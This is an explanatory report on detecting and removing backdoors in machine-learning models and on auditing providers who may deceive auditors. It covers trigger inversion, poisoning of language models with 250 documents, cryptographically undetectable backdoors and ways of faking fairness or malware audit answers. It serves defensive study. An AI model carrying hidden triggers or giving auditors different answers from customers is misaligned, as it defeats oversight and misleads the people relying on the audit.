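Trigger inversion runs the model and tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, the basic procedure is:

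1. Choose a class that the attacker might have targeted, and take clean images of other classes.
2. Add the same random patch to all of them and measure how strongly the model favours the chosen class.
3. Use the model's gradients, which show how each pixel affects that result, to improve the patch while penalising its size.
4. Repeat until the patch stops improving, then try the other classes.

A large enough patch can make a model assign images to almost any class, for instance by covering the whole image with a picture of a stop sign. A class that needs an unusually small patch is evidence of a backdoor. If most classes need about 400 pixels and one needs 25, that class is worth investigating.

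The search can take a long time because a model with 100 classes needs 100 searches, or 9,900 if the backdoor might affect only one source class. K-Arm works on the most promising class for a few steps at a time and then chooses again, which cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with two earlier scanners. Object detectors, which locate several things in one picture, took even longer to scan. Existing scanners needed about 50 hours per model, while NIST allowed ten minutes. A new method, ODSCAN, finished in a few hundred seconds.

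Text presents a different problem because a word can't be changed by a small amount. PICCOLO, a method for language classifiers, represents an unknown trigger word as a mixture of every word in the vocabulary. It can then adjust the proportions gradually, and the words that end up with the largest proportions are the likely triggers. PICCOLO reached a ROC-AUC of around 0.9 in tests on 3,839 models.

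For models that write text, a method called BAIT searches for the attacker's chosen response instead of the trigger. A model that learns to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence also learns that each word of that sentence strongly predicts the next. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first word of the response to a set of ordinary prompts. It reports a backdoor if the model then continues with the same words, with near certainty, whatever the prompt. This approach suits fixed responses, but a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code in many different ways may leave no such sentence to find.

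A reconstructed trigger is stronger evidence than a score because the provider can test it, but people may not recognise what it depicts. In a 2024 competition, one entry used an image generator to make reconstructed triggers clearer, and 100 people tried to identify each one from eight options. 92% of them identified a clownfish, but only 3% identified an apple, which is worse than guessing.

### Malware detectors and other rounds

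The table gives the best ROC-AUC for each method in the summaries by Reese and colleagues. A dash means the summaries list no score.

| Models in the round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Traffic sign classifiers, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| PDF malware detectors, December 2022 | 0.99 | – |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
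| Android malware detectors, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic detectors, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

Weight analysis depends heavily on having similar models to learn from, as the two object detection rounds show. The first round used two network designs and one dataset. The second used a wider variety of both, and the score for weight analysis fell from 0.96 to 0.75, while trigger inversion's fell only slightly.

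The backdoors in the malware detectors were realistic. For the PDF round, the testers described each document by 135 numbers, such as its page count, and found which ones most influenced a clean model. They set between 3 and 30 of them to particular values in some of the harmless training files and left the labels correct. The model learned to treat that combination as a sign of a harmless file, so a malicious PDF with the same values could pass. The testers kept only combinations that a working PDF could have.

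For Android apps, the trigger could involve only the permissions and hardware that an app requests. An existing detection method scored 0.87 overall in the testers' trials and 0.62 against one kind of backdoor. But the teams reached 0.99.

The models in the botnet round come closest to a commercial intrusion detector. They read the first 784 bytes of a network connection as a small greyscale image, and the trigger sat in the data the connection carried. A score of 0.72 means a clean model looked more suspicious than a backdoored one in about 28% of pairs. The botnet models were larger than the PDF detectors, and the teams had 48 labelled examples instead of 120. Either difference could explain the lower score.

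Someone auditing a commercial product would usually have no labelled example models. They could train some if they knew the product's design and had suitable data, but this takes far more compute for a language model than for a small PDF detector. All the detectors in these three rounds were neural networks, so the scores do not carry over to detectors built from decision trees, such as the EMBER models.

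### Backdoors that work only some of the time

The perfect score for language models applies to very reliable backdoors. NIST admitted a backdoored language model to the April 2024 round only if every trigger in it had an attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's result) above 95%. Many attackers could use less reliable backdoors, because they can try again after a failure.

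The testers also tried the detectors on models they had rejected because their backdoors were too weak. The first trial used models that answer questions about a text. Models in the official round had to score at least 0.75 on a measure of how well the backdoor worked, but most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The testers reran every detector submitted up to March 2024. The median loss in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05, so weaker backdoors were nearly as easy to find as strong ones.

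The second trial used language models from the April 2024 round. Four teams' detectors had scored a perfect 1.0 on the official test. The testers ran these detectors on 12 models in which every trigger worked less than 95% of the time. Their results varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing.

Both the official test, which had 12 models, and the trial were small. If six of the 12 had backdoors, a detector would rank all six above the clean models by luck only once in 924 attempts, so the detectors had found a real difference. But a detector that misses 39% of such backdoors still has a 5% chance of catching all six. The trial with weaker backdoors is also too small to measure precisely how much performance drops. It does show that a detector could score perfectly on the official test and still be nearly useless on models from the same source that were excluded only because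 they missed the entry standard.

A plausible explanation is that some methods look for a response that the model gives with unusual certainty, and a less thoroughly trained backdoor produces less certainty. The attacker's training method matters too. In another experiment on 40 models from this round's pool, the testers trained simple classifiers to recognise from a model's internal state when a known backdoor was active. The average best ROC-AUC was 0.998 when the planted response always came directly after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. An auditor should therefore ask a seller of backdoor detectors for results at several attack success rates and for more than one way of planting the backdoor.

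### Detectors that learned the test

Some detectors were tuned too closely to the models NIST published. In the February 2021 round for image classifiers, one team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the published models and poorly on the withheld ones. Its fifth did worse on the published models but better on the withheld ones, which suggests the team had corrected the problem.

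Reese and colleagues also tested detectors from each of three image rounds on models from the other two. One team's detectors from December 2020 did well on that round but poorly on the rounds before and after it, although all three rounds used image classifiers. Another team's later detectors worked on a wider range of models. The testers found no sign that teams had extracted the answers through repeated submissions, since scores on the official test were not much better than on the third set.

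With this check, the testers could not rule out that a detector had learned how NIST plants backdoors, because the same organisations planted them in all three sets of a round. A real attacker can use a different method, and can also run the published detectors on a model before releasing it.

### Planted or natural

Trigger inversion often finds patches that nobody planted, because classifiers also develop natural vulnerabilities. For example, a small patch with a strong natural feature can move images from one class to another. The Ex-Ray method is designed to filter out such patches by comparing the trigger with the ordinary difference between the two classes.

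Suppose a face recognition model distinguishes Alex from Brian only by their noses. Ex-Ray finds the smallest set of neurons that, when swapped between pictures of the two men, swaps the model's answers. It then finds the neurons through which the suspected trigger works. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger is another version of Brian's nose, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of three existing scanners by 2% to 41%.

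An attacker could exploit that reasoning by using a natural feature as the trigger. Reese and colleagues describe attacks that leave the pictures unaltered but mislabel some of them, such as those that contain a red car. Ex-Ray might then misclassify a planted backdoor as natural.

Intrusion detectors can also develop natural weaknesses. A month after the botnet round, the testers repeated it with random network addresses to stop models from relying on the addresses in the training data. An attacker could exploit a model that had learned to trust certain addresses. A buyer would need other evidence, such as records of who changed the training data, to show that a supplier had planted such a weakness.

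### Repair without a guarantee

Discarding a large model because of one backdoor is expensive, so TrojAI later included rounds for repairing models. The testers scored repairs by fidelity, which multiplies the share of attack success that the repair removed by the share of ordinary performance that it preserved:

fidelity = ((attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before) × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

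If a repair cuts attack success from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

Repairing image classifiers went well. One method compares a model's internal response to a new image with its responses to 300 reference images and corrects the response if it looks abnormal. This cut attack success to 7% and kept accuracy on clean images at 96%. However, the method had learned from other models with known backdoors, and in a separate test, attack success rose from 18% to 29% when the reference images came from a different source.

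Language models were much harder to repair. In a leaderboard snapshot from December 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and the backdoors still worked 66% of the time. Even 0.52 overstates how well the method worked, because the scoring automatically gave clean models full marks for removing the attack. Another entry reduced attack success to 41%, but its repaired models scored only 25% on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, which is no better than random guessing.

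The testers could measure attack success only because they had planted the triggers. An auditor who repairs a suspect model can check that any reconstructed trigger no longer works, but cannot test a trigger that nobody has found. Retraining may also hide a backdoor instead of removing it. Reese and colleagues cite experiments in which training a language model to behave safely sometimes had this effect, because it taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. They consider complete removal an unsolved problem.

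### Two hundred and fifty documents

Attackers may need very little access to plant a backdoor in a language model. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

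They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, giving larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no noticeable difference. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their percentage when the researchers fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests after a trigger.

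Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the experiments stopped at 13 billion weights, so the figure of 250 cannot be assumed to hold for more complex behaviours or larger models. Further training on clean text also weakened, slowly and unevenly, a related backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Still, a provider cannot dismiss the risk of poisoning just because strangers contributed only a tiny share of the data. It would take a separate experiment to find out whether the same holds for malware detectors.

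### The undetectability theorem

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors would defeat any practical detector, even if more research improves TrojAI's. In the paper's scenario, a buyer pays an outside company to train a classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change the classifier's decision on any input by altering that input slightly.

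"Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. No algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, can tell the backdoored classifier from an honest one noticeably better than by guessing. Somebody with unlimited computing power could. The theorem has two versions:

- **Black-box access.** An attacker can put an undetectable backdoor into any classifier, provided that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them.
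- **White-box access.** For certain simple networks, the backdoor stays undetectable even if the auditor has all the weights and the training data. This holds for networks built on random Fourier features if certain lattice problems are hard, which means roughly that nobody can efficiently find short vectors in a high-dimensional grid. For a network with one hidden layer of a common type, it holds if it is hard to detect a small, fully connected group hidden in a large random network of links (the planted clique problem).

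The black-box version uses a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A classifier could behave normally on every input except those that carry a valid signature. An auditor who sends it test inputs will never find one that triggers the backdoor, because that would require forging a signature. An auditor who can read the model may notice the signature check, so this version does not protect the attacker against white-box access.

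The white-box version hides the backdoor in the random numbers that training starts from. The attacker replaces them with numbers that look random but contain a pattern related to the key, and otherwise trains the model honestly on the buyer's data. Spotting the pattern would require solving the lattice or clique problem, so weight analysis would fail on such a model however many labelled examples the auditor had.

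All these assumptions are unproven, and AI systems solved hard mathematical problems so quickly in 2026 that it is reasonable to ask whether the assumptions still hold. A faster algorithm refutes them only if it runs in polynomial time. If it only beats exponential time, the attacker would need longer keys. For example, researchers have long known an algorithm for the planted clique problem that is much faster than exponential but slower than polynomial, and it does not refute the assumption. A proof that P equals NP would rule out one-way functions, but that question remains open. A polynomial-time solution to the lattice problems would also undermine much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, so it would be hard to overlook.

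### What a buyer can still do

The white-box theorem does not cover the deep networks that most providers sell. Training these networks repeatedly adjusts their random starting numbers, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors could survive this. They call the result a proof of concept. It shows that a clean search result can never prove in general that a model has no backdoor, but it does not show that searching an ordinary malware detector for backdoors is hopeless.

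Backdoors planted only through poisoned labels also have a weakness. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) points out that the model must learn from examples which inputs are triggers, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could repeat the training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot plant the backdoor this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, an easy secret rule could be both planted and recovered, but with a cryptographically hard rule both attacker and defender did no better than chance.

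This result concerns reconstructing the trigger rule after somebody has collected examples of triggered inputs, which an auditor with a suspect model seldom has. It does not guarantee that the auditor will detect the backdoor. It also appears not to cover TrojAI's malware backdoors, because the attacker trains the model on harmless files with the trigger and later uses malicious files with the same trigger.

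A buyer can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the buyer chooses a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results, which cancels out the u. Each of the three questions looks random, so errors planted for a particular x and y no longer matter. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³), so repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely.

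This works because the structure of addition makes it possible to compute one answer from others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for cases where the correct answers approximately follow a linear or polynomial formula, or a rule such as a shallow decision tree. Nobody has shown that the difference between malicious and harmless files has such a structure, so the method is not yet available for malware detectors.

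Randomized smoothing, described earlier, is less demanding but also protects less. It only queries the model on slightly altered copies of the input and takes the majority answer. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that it neutralises backdoors triggered by alterations that are small compared with the added noise. An attacker who knows how much noise the buyer will add can prepare a larger alteration. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues note that an attacker can also corrupt the model's answers for a whole neighbourhood of inputs, which makes the majority answer there wrong.

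A buyer can avoid the problem that the theorem describes by training the model itself, or by supplying the random numbers and obtaining proof that the company followed the agreed procedure. Either way, the company has no opportunity to plant this kind of backdoor. Producing such a proof requires considerably more computation from the company than training alone. The buyer must also be able to specify the procedure, so these proofs suit a company that only rents out computers better than one hired for its expertise. They do not protect against poisoned data. A company that faithfully trains a language model on a collection with 250 poisoned documents can prove that it followed the procedure and still deliver a model with a backdoor.

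## Audits the company can see coming: Meta's ad library and hidden test sets

A provider can mislead an auditor without changing the model, by giving the auditor different answers from the ones customers get. This is easiest when the provider knows what the auditor will ask, and regulators usually announce their audits. In one well-documented case, Meta prepared for the questions it expected about its handling of scam advertisements.

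### Running the regulator's searches first

Meta uses an AI security system to estimate how likely each advertiser on Facebook and Instagram is to be committing fraud. According to internal documents that Reuters reviewed, Meta banned advertisers only when that likelihood was at least 95%, and charged higher prices to suspected advertisers below that threshold. Meta also runs the Ad Library, a public database where anyone can search the ads on its platforms by keyword.

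In 2024, Japanese regulators were searching Meta's ad library to judge how well the company dealt with scams, and Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described Meta's reaction in a December 2025 article, included in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users searched for most in the library, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. They did not need to know which searches came from regulators, because they covered the most popular ones.

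Within a few months, staff reported finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week and none on the last four days. A Japanese legislator praised the decline, and Japan did not introduce the verification rule. Meta then compiled keyword lists for other countries, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that this was misleading. He said Meta had deleted the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, and that fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platforms. He added that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year.

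Stone is right that the deleted ads were really gone, but the search results may have improved far more than the platforms did. If a country has 10,000 scam ads and the popular searches find 500 of them, deleting those 500 clears the scams from those search results but removes only 5% of the total. The fall in user reports is better evidence because Meta doesn't choose which ads people report, though it does count the reports.

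Horwitz also ran a test that Meta could not anticipate. In November 2025 he bought ads that broke Meta's rules by promising a return of 10% a week, and more than 20,000 users saw them. He placed them through agencies whose accounts had special protection, so the result may not hold for ordinary accounts, where Meta's systems often shut down flagged ads at once. A handful of ads is also too few to show how often the filter fails. But Meta had no reason to treat these ads differently from any others, so the failure was genuine.

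On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The criticism concerns how Meta assessed and reduced the risk of scam ads (Smalley, *European Commission*, 2026). AsiaOne's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports that the Commission counted millions of deceptive ads, and that Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and pointed to the 159 million ads it had taken down in a year. Nobody can calculate a miss rate from these two figures, because they may cover different periods and use different definitions of a scam ad.

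### Why more questions do not help

Meta improved its results by deleting real ads, but a company that answers an auditor's questions directly can give false answers. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) consider an auditor who can only send questions through an interface the company set up for audits. They prove that this auditor cannot detect any manipulation that makes the answers satisfy the rule.

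For an audit to be useful, some set of answers to the auditor's questions must satisfy the rule; otherwise every company would fail. A dishonest company can find such a set and return it, and the auditor then sees exactly what an honest, compliant company would have sent. Asking more questions through the same interface does not solve this problem, so the auditor needs a second source of information that the company does not control.

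Audits of security products have the same weakness. A provider that recognises an auditor's test files could have its analysts classify them by hand, then report the analysts' verdicts as the detector's.

### Two answers out of 400

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) calculates how few answers a dishonest provider has to change to pass a fairness audit. The audit tests for demographic parity, which requires a system to give favourable answers equally often to two groups, such as men and women who apply for a loan. The system passes if the gap d between the two groups' approval rates is no larger than a tolerance ε.

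Suppose an auditor submits applications from 200 men and 200 women, and ε is 0.10. The model approves 120 men (60%) and 98 women (49%), so the gap is 0.11 and the system fails. If the provider reports two more women as approved, their reported rate rises to 50% and the system passes.

In general, one changed answer moves the gap by at most 1/n_min, where n_min is the size of the smaller group. The number of changes m must therefore satisfy:

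m ≥ (|d| − ε) × n_min

In the example, this is 0.01 × 200 = 2 changes. If only 40 of the 400 applicants were women, one change would be enough, so an unbalanced test is easier to cheat on. The provider only has to overwrite a few answers before they reach the auditor, without retraining anything.

The auditor can set a trap by including canaries, which are test items whose honest answers the auditor already knows. If the provider changes the answer to a canary, the auditor notices. Let n be the number of test items, k the number of canaries, and q the probability that a canary looks like any other item to the provider. The chance of catching the provider is then:

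1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

With two changes among 400 answers, five canaries and q = 0.8, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.996⁵, or about 2%. Raising it to 50% would take 173 canaries.

Godinot and colleagues suggest labeling canaries either by paying people or by sending the items to the provider's public service. People supply the correct answer, which an honest provider's model may get wrong. One model in the experiments described below was right only 67% of the time, so an honest provider using it would contradict at least one of five such canaries in about 86% of audits. To prove manipulation, the auditor needs the answers that the model gives to ordinary customers, which the second method collects.

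Correct labels can also limit cheating because a provider that changes many answers may make its system look implausibly inaccurate. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) derives limits on how much unfairness a provider can hide from an auditor who has labelled data. These limits hold only while the data stays secret.

### Retrieving answers in secret

The protocol that Godinot and colleagues propose keeps the provider from learning which answers the auditor will use:

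1. The provider and the auditor agree on a large candidate set, for example 2,000 loan applications.
2. The provider runs its model on all of them and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the table, which, like a hash, would expose any later change.
3. The auditor chooses 400 applications at random and fetches the answers by private information retrieval, a technique for reading an entry in somebody else's database without revealing which one.
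4. The auditor calculates the gap in the sample and checks the canaries.

Private information retrieval lets the auditor look up an answer without revealing to the provider which one. Suppose the table holds four answers, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor sends the list 0, 0, 1, 0, with each number encrypted separately. The provider multiplies every answer by the number in the same position and adds up the results: 1×0 + 0×0 + 1×1 + 1×0 = 1. The encryption scheme lets the provider do this arithmetic without decrypting the list or the total. Only the auditor can decrypt the total, which is the third answer. Since the numbers are encrypted and the provider performs the same operation on every entry, it cannot tell which one the auditor wanted.

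Retrieval is fast enough for real audits. A million yes-or-no answers fit into 128 kilobytes, and retrieving one from a database of that size took about a millisecond. Retrieval from an eight-gigabyte database took less than four seconds. The provider's main extra work is running its model on the whole candidate set.

### How many changes a cheat needs

A provider that does not know the sample has to make the whole table look acceptable. It also needs a safety margin, because a random sample may have a larger gap than the table. Godinot and colleagues prove that a provider can pass with probability at least 1 − δ by making this many changes:

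m = (|d_C| − ε + γ) × N_min, where γ = √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)

Here d_C is the gap in the candidate set, N_min is the size of the smaller group in that set, and γ is the safety margin. With 200 people from each group in the sample and δ = 5%, γ is about 0.21. By the formula, a provider hiding a disparity of 0.01 in a balanced candidate set of 2,000 would change 220 answers, or 11% of them. Five canaries would then catch the provider 37% of the time instead of 2%.

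That comparison overstates the protocol's strength. The theorem gives a number of changes that is enough to pass, but it does not rule out passing with fewer. The paper's abstract nevertheless claims that a provider "must falsify a significantly larger number of responses". The formula also fails in the loan example. With a tolerance of 0.10 and a margin of 0.21, the provider would have to bring the gap down to −0.11, but the size of a gap cannot be less than zero. The refined margin in the paper's appendix, about 0.19 here, would still require a negative gap.

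A direct calculation is more informative. Suppose the candidate set has 1,000 men and 1,000 women with the approval rates given above, and the sample contains 200 of each. A normal approximation gives these chances:

| Audit | Answers changed | Chance that the gap passes | Chance that five canaries catch the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known set of 400 | 2 (0.5%) | 100% | 2% |
| Hidden sample from 2,000 | None | 43% | 0% |
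| Hidden sample from 2,000 | 10 (0.5%) | 52% | 2% |
| Hidden sample from 2,000 | 80 (4%) | 95% | 15% |

The second row reflects sampling error rather than cheating. A sample of 400 is too small to distinguish a gap of 0.11 from one of 0.10, so a provider that breaks the rule slightly will often pass by luck.

Detection depends on the share of answers changed, so the canaries catch ten changes in 2,000 answers as often as two in 400. Enlarging the candidate set to 20,000 would raise the number of changes from ten to 100 but leave the share at 0.5%. Overwriting 100 answers takes a provider hardly more effort than overwriting ten, though Godinot and colleagues count the larger number of changes as a separate benefit.

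Detection improves because a provider that wants to be 95% sure of passing needs a safety margin, so it has to change 80 answers instead of ten. A provider that accepts a 50% chance of passing needs no margin, so the protocol does little to deter cheating if one that fails can quietly try again. A larger audit sample measures the gap more precisely, but it also shrinks the margin, which makes cheating harder to detect.

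### Credit, COMPAS and hate speech

Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to models trained on three datasets: credit card customers who might default, American defendants who might reoffend (the COMPAS data), and social media posts that might contain hate speech. They varied the protected attribute, which gave seven settings. In each, the provider wanted to hide half of its gap and have an 80% chance of passing, and the audit sample was half the size of the candidate set. The table shows one setting from each dataset, with 50 canaries.

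| Data and attribute | Gap | Changes, known set | Changes, hidden sample | Detection, known set | Detection, hidden sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, gender | 0.028 | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| COMPAS, race | 0.164 | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| Hate speech, language | 0.008 | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Detection was lowest for hate speech, where the gap was tiny and the smaller group made up only 8% of the data. Fifty canaries were almost useless there under either protocol.

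Hiding the sample often roughly doubled the chance of detection, but the factor of two follows from the set-up. In all seven settings the safety margin was larger than the tolerance, so the provider could not reach the theorem's target. Godinot and colleagues assumed that it would instead close the gap entirely, the most it could do, which takes twice as large a share of changes as closing half of it. If the provider had wanted to hide only a tenth of its gap in the credit data, the same reasoning would have produced a factor of ten.

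A provider that was really cheating would probably make fewer changes. For COMPAS and race, a normal approximation suggests that about 94 changes, rather than 156, would give the provider its 80% chance of passing. Fifty canaries would catch those 94 changes about 75% of the time. That still beats the ordinary audit's 68%, but by much less than the reported 90% suggests. All these detection rates come from the canary formula, and nobody has yet tested the protocol on a company that was trying to cheat.

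### From approval rates to missed malware

The method carries over to security systems because a miss rate is also a share of answers. Godinot and colleagues extend their theorem to differences in true positive rates, the share of real cases that a system flags. For a malware detector, that share is one minus the miss rate. With a simple upper limit on misses, a provider whose detector exceeds the limit must change at least this many answers in a known test set:

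m ≥ (miss rate − permitted miss rate) × number of malicious files

Suppose a test set contains 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, and a detector may miss at most 5% of the malicious ones. If it misses 30, or 6%, changing five of those answers from "harmless" to "malicious" is enough to pass.

Those five false reports are also correct classifications. In a fairness audit, a falsified answer may contradict the truth, but here the provider cheats by reporting the right answer where its product gives the wrong one, so a canary that an expert labelled "malicious" would never expose the cheating. The auditor needs malicious files that the product on sale is known to miss. If the provider reports such a file as detected, the audited system differs from the product.

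Canaries of this kind are also far more effective. With q = 0.8 as before, five canaries drawn at random from all 1,000 files would catch the five changes about 2% of the time. If the five canaries come from the 30 missed files instead, each has a one in six chance of being among the changed answers, and the chance of detection rises to about 51%. An auditor who adds files to the test because the product misses them must leave them out when calculating the miss rate.

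An auditor who can check five files against the product can often check all of them by buying a copy, as Skylight did with Cylance's antivirus. For products on general sale, an unannounced purchase is simpler than cryptography and harder to cheat. Hidden sampling is more useful for systems that an outsider cannot buy, such as a bank's fraud detector. The canaries could then come from the operator's logs of past decisions, provided the model has not changed since.

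A low limit on the miss rate can also put the theorem's target out of reach. With 500 malicious files in the sample, a standard bound of the kind used in the theorem gives a safety margin of about five percentage points. Few buyers would accept a miss rate that high, so this would usually happen. A cautious provider would simply correct every miss in the candidate set.

The provider could do so because it sees the whole set. It might run the files through a slower and better model, or give them to analysts, and no choice of sample would reveal this. Here the size of the candidate set does matter, because analysts are expensive. At 15 minutes per file, they would need 100 hours for 400 files and 5,000 hours for 20,000. Running a stronger AI model would cost much less. The provider can also train its next detector on the files, so each audit needs new files.

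Godinot and colleagues mention a stronger design, in which the provider runs its model on encrypted questions that it cannot read. This would remove the need for a shared candidate set, but computing on encrypted data is slow and often requires changes to the model.

### A different model after the audit

The digest stops the provider from changing its table of answers, but not from changing the model. A provider could fill in the table with a careful model and sell one that is cheaper to run the next day, or sell the cheaper one all along. The audit would then show only that the provider could produce acceptable answers to those questions. Showing that the deployed model is the one that was tested requires other tools, such as secure hardware or cryptographic proofs.

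The auditor still has a set of answers that the provider cannot disown. If the auditor later gets access to the deployed system, it can submit the same 400 items and compare the answers. If all 400 match, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the audited and deployed systems disagree on less than 0.75% of similar inputs. A mismatch needs explaining but does not prove fraud, because the provider may have updated its model for good reasons. The rules should therefore require the provider to keep the audited version.

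Auditors can often observe a deployed system only indirectly. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show that an imperfect second source can still help if the auditor knows its error rate. In a test on census data, the auditor had to infer people's gender from their names and was right 94.2% of the time. At that accuracy, about seven of 127 comparisons would appear mismatched even if the company were honest, so the auditor would accuse it only if there were clearly more. This method detected manipulation 70% of the time. The auditor must estimate the error rate independently, because a company that supplies the estimate can inflate it to pass off manipulation as noise.

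Auditors can also catch false answers by examining the model's internal calculations. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained neural networks to recognise when a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. They varied how much of the model the auditor could see, the number of queries and the size of the auditor's network. Access to the model mattered most, and its early layers helped more than the later ones, plausibly because they still closely reflect the input. The 1,500 models tested were small classifiers, and the auditor's network had learned from labelled examples of honest and manipulated answers. Someone auditing a commercial detector would first have to produce such examples, and would also need to check that the internal values came from the model customers use.

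## Proving which model was tested: secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

If a malware detector runs on customers' own computers, they can use a hash to check whether the provider switched models after the audit. But if the product sends files to the provider's servers, customers see only the verdicts, and the provider can attach the approved hash to every verdict, whichever model produced it.

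*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) warns that providers may use smaller models than they promised to save money. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists other savings, such as storing the weights with fewer bits, cutting long inputs short, or returning a stored answer to a similar request. If a provider does this only occasionally, customers cannot tell from the answers. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that a company reselling access to a model, or an attacker who tampers with the answers on their way to the customer, could also make the switch.

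An auditor with a copy of the weights and control of the servers could confirm which model was tested, but few providers would agree to that. With secure hardware or zero-knowledge proofs, an auditor can check without being given the weights.

### Running the test in a sealed computer

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer designed so that even the operator cannot read or alter it. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and keeps all other software out. When the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the software inside it and signs the hashes with a secret key that never leaves the chip. Anyone can check this signed statement, called an attestation, with the hardware maker's public key.

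Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves both for the audit and for the service that customers use afterwards:

1. An enclave starts from a published software image and creates a fresh encryption key. The hardware signs a statement containing the hash of the image and the key.
2. The provider and the auditor each check the signature and compare the hash with that of the published image. The provider then sends its model in encrypted form, and the auditor sends the test questions and the program that marks them.
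3. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the test and outputs a single overall score.
4. The hardware signs a statement with the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the score, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
5. To serve customers, the provider loads its model into another enclave, which hashes the model and shuts down if the hash differs from the one in the log.
6. The customer sends an encrypted question. The answer comes with a signed statement that links the model, the question, the answer and the audit score.

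The design has six security goals. Attestations must identify the exact model and the approved test, and customers must be able to verify each answer. The weights and the test must stay secret, but anyone must be able to rebuild and inspect the enclave's software. Each customer's session must start with empty memory, so that nothing from one customer's questions reaches another customer.

The provider never sees the test, so it cannot prepare special answers for the auditor. The auditor's program also runs next to the decrypted weights, so in principle it could search them for signs of a backdoor and report only the result. This would give the auditor some of the benefits of white-box access without a copy of the model.

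### What the enclave cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested this on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta language model with 8 billion weights. They compressed the model to 4 bits per weight to save memory. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, XSum (summaries of documents) and ToxicChat (user messages, some of which try to provoke toxic replies). For comparison, they ran the compressed model on the same number of processor cores without an enclave, and an uncompressed version on a graphics processor (GPU).

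| | Enclave | No enclave | GPU, uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

By the prices in the paper's table, running the language model in an enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on a GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the run without an enclave. Most of the extra cost comes from using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU. The enclave itself reduced speed by only 10%, but it doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves with GPUs to bring the overhead down to about five times. A malware detector made of 500 small decision trees needs no GPU, so an enclave might only double its cost.

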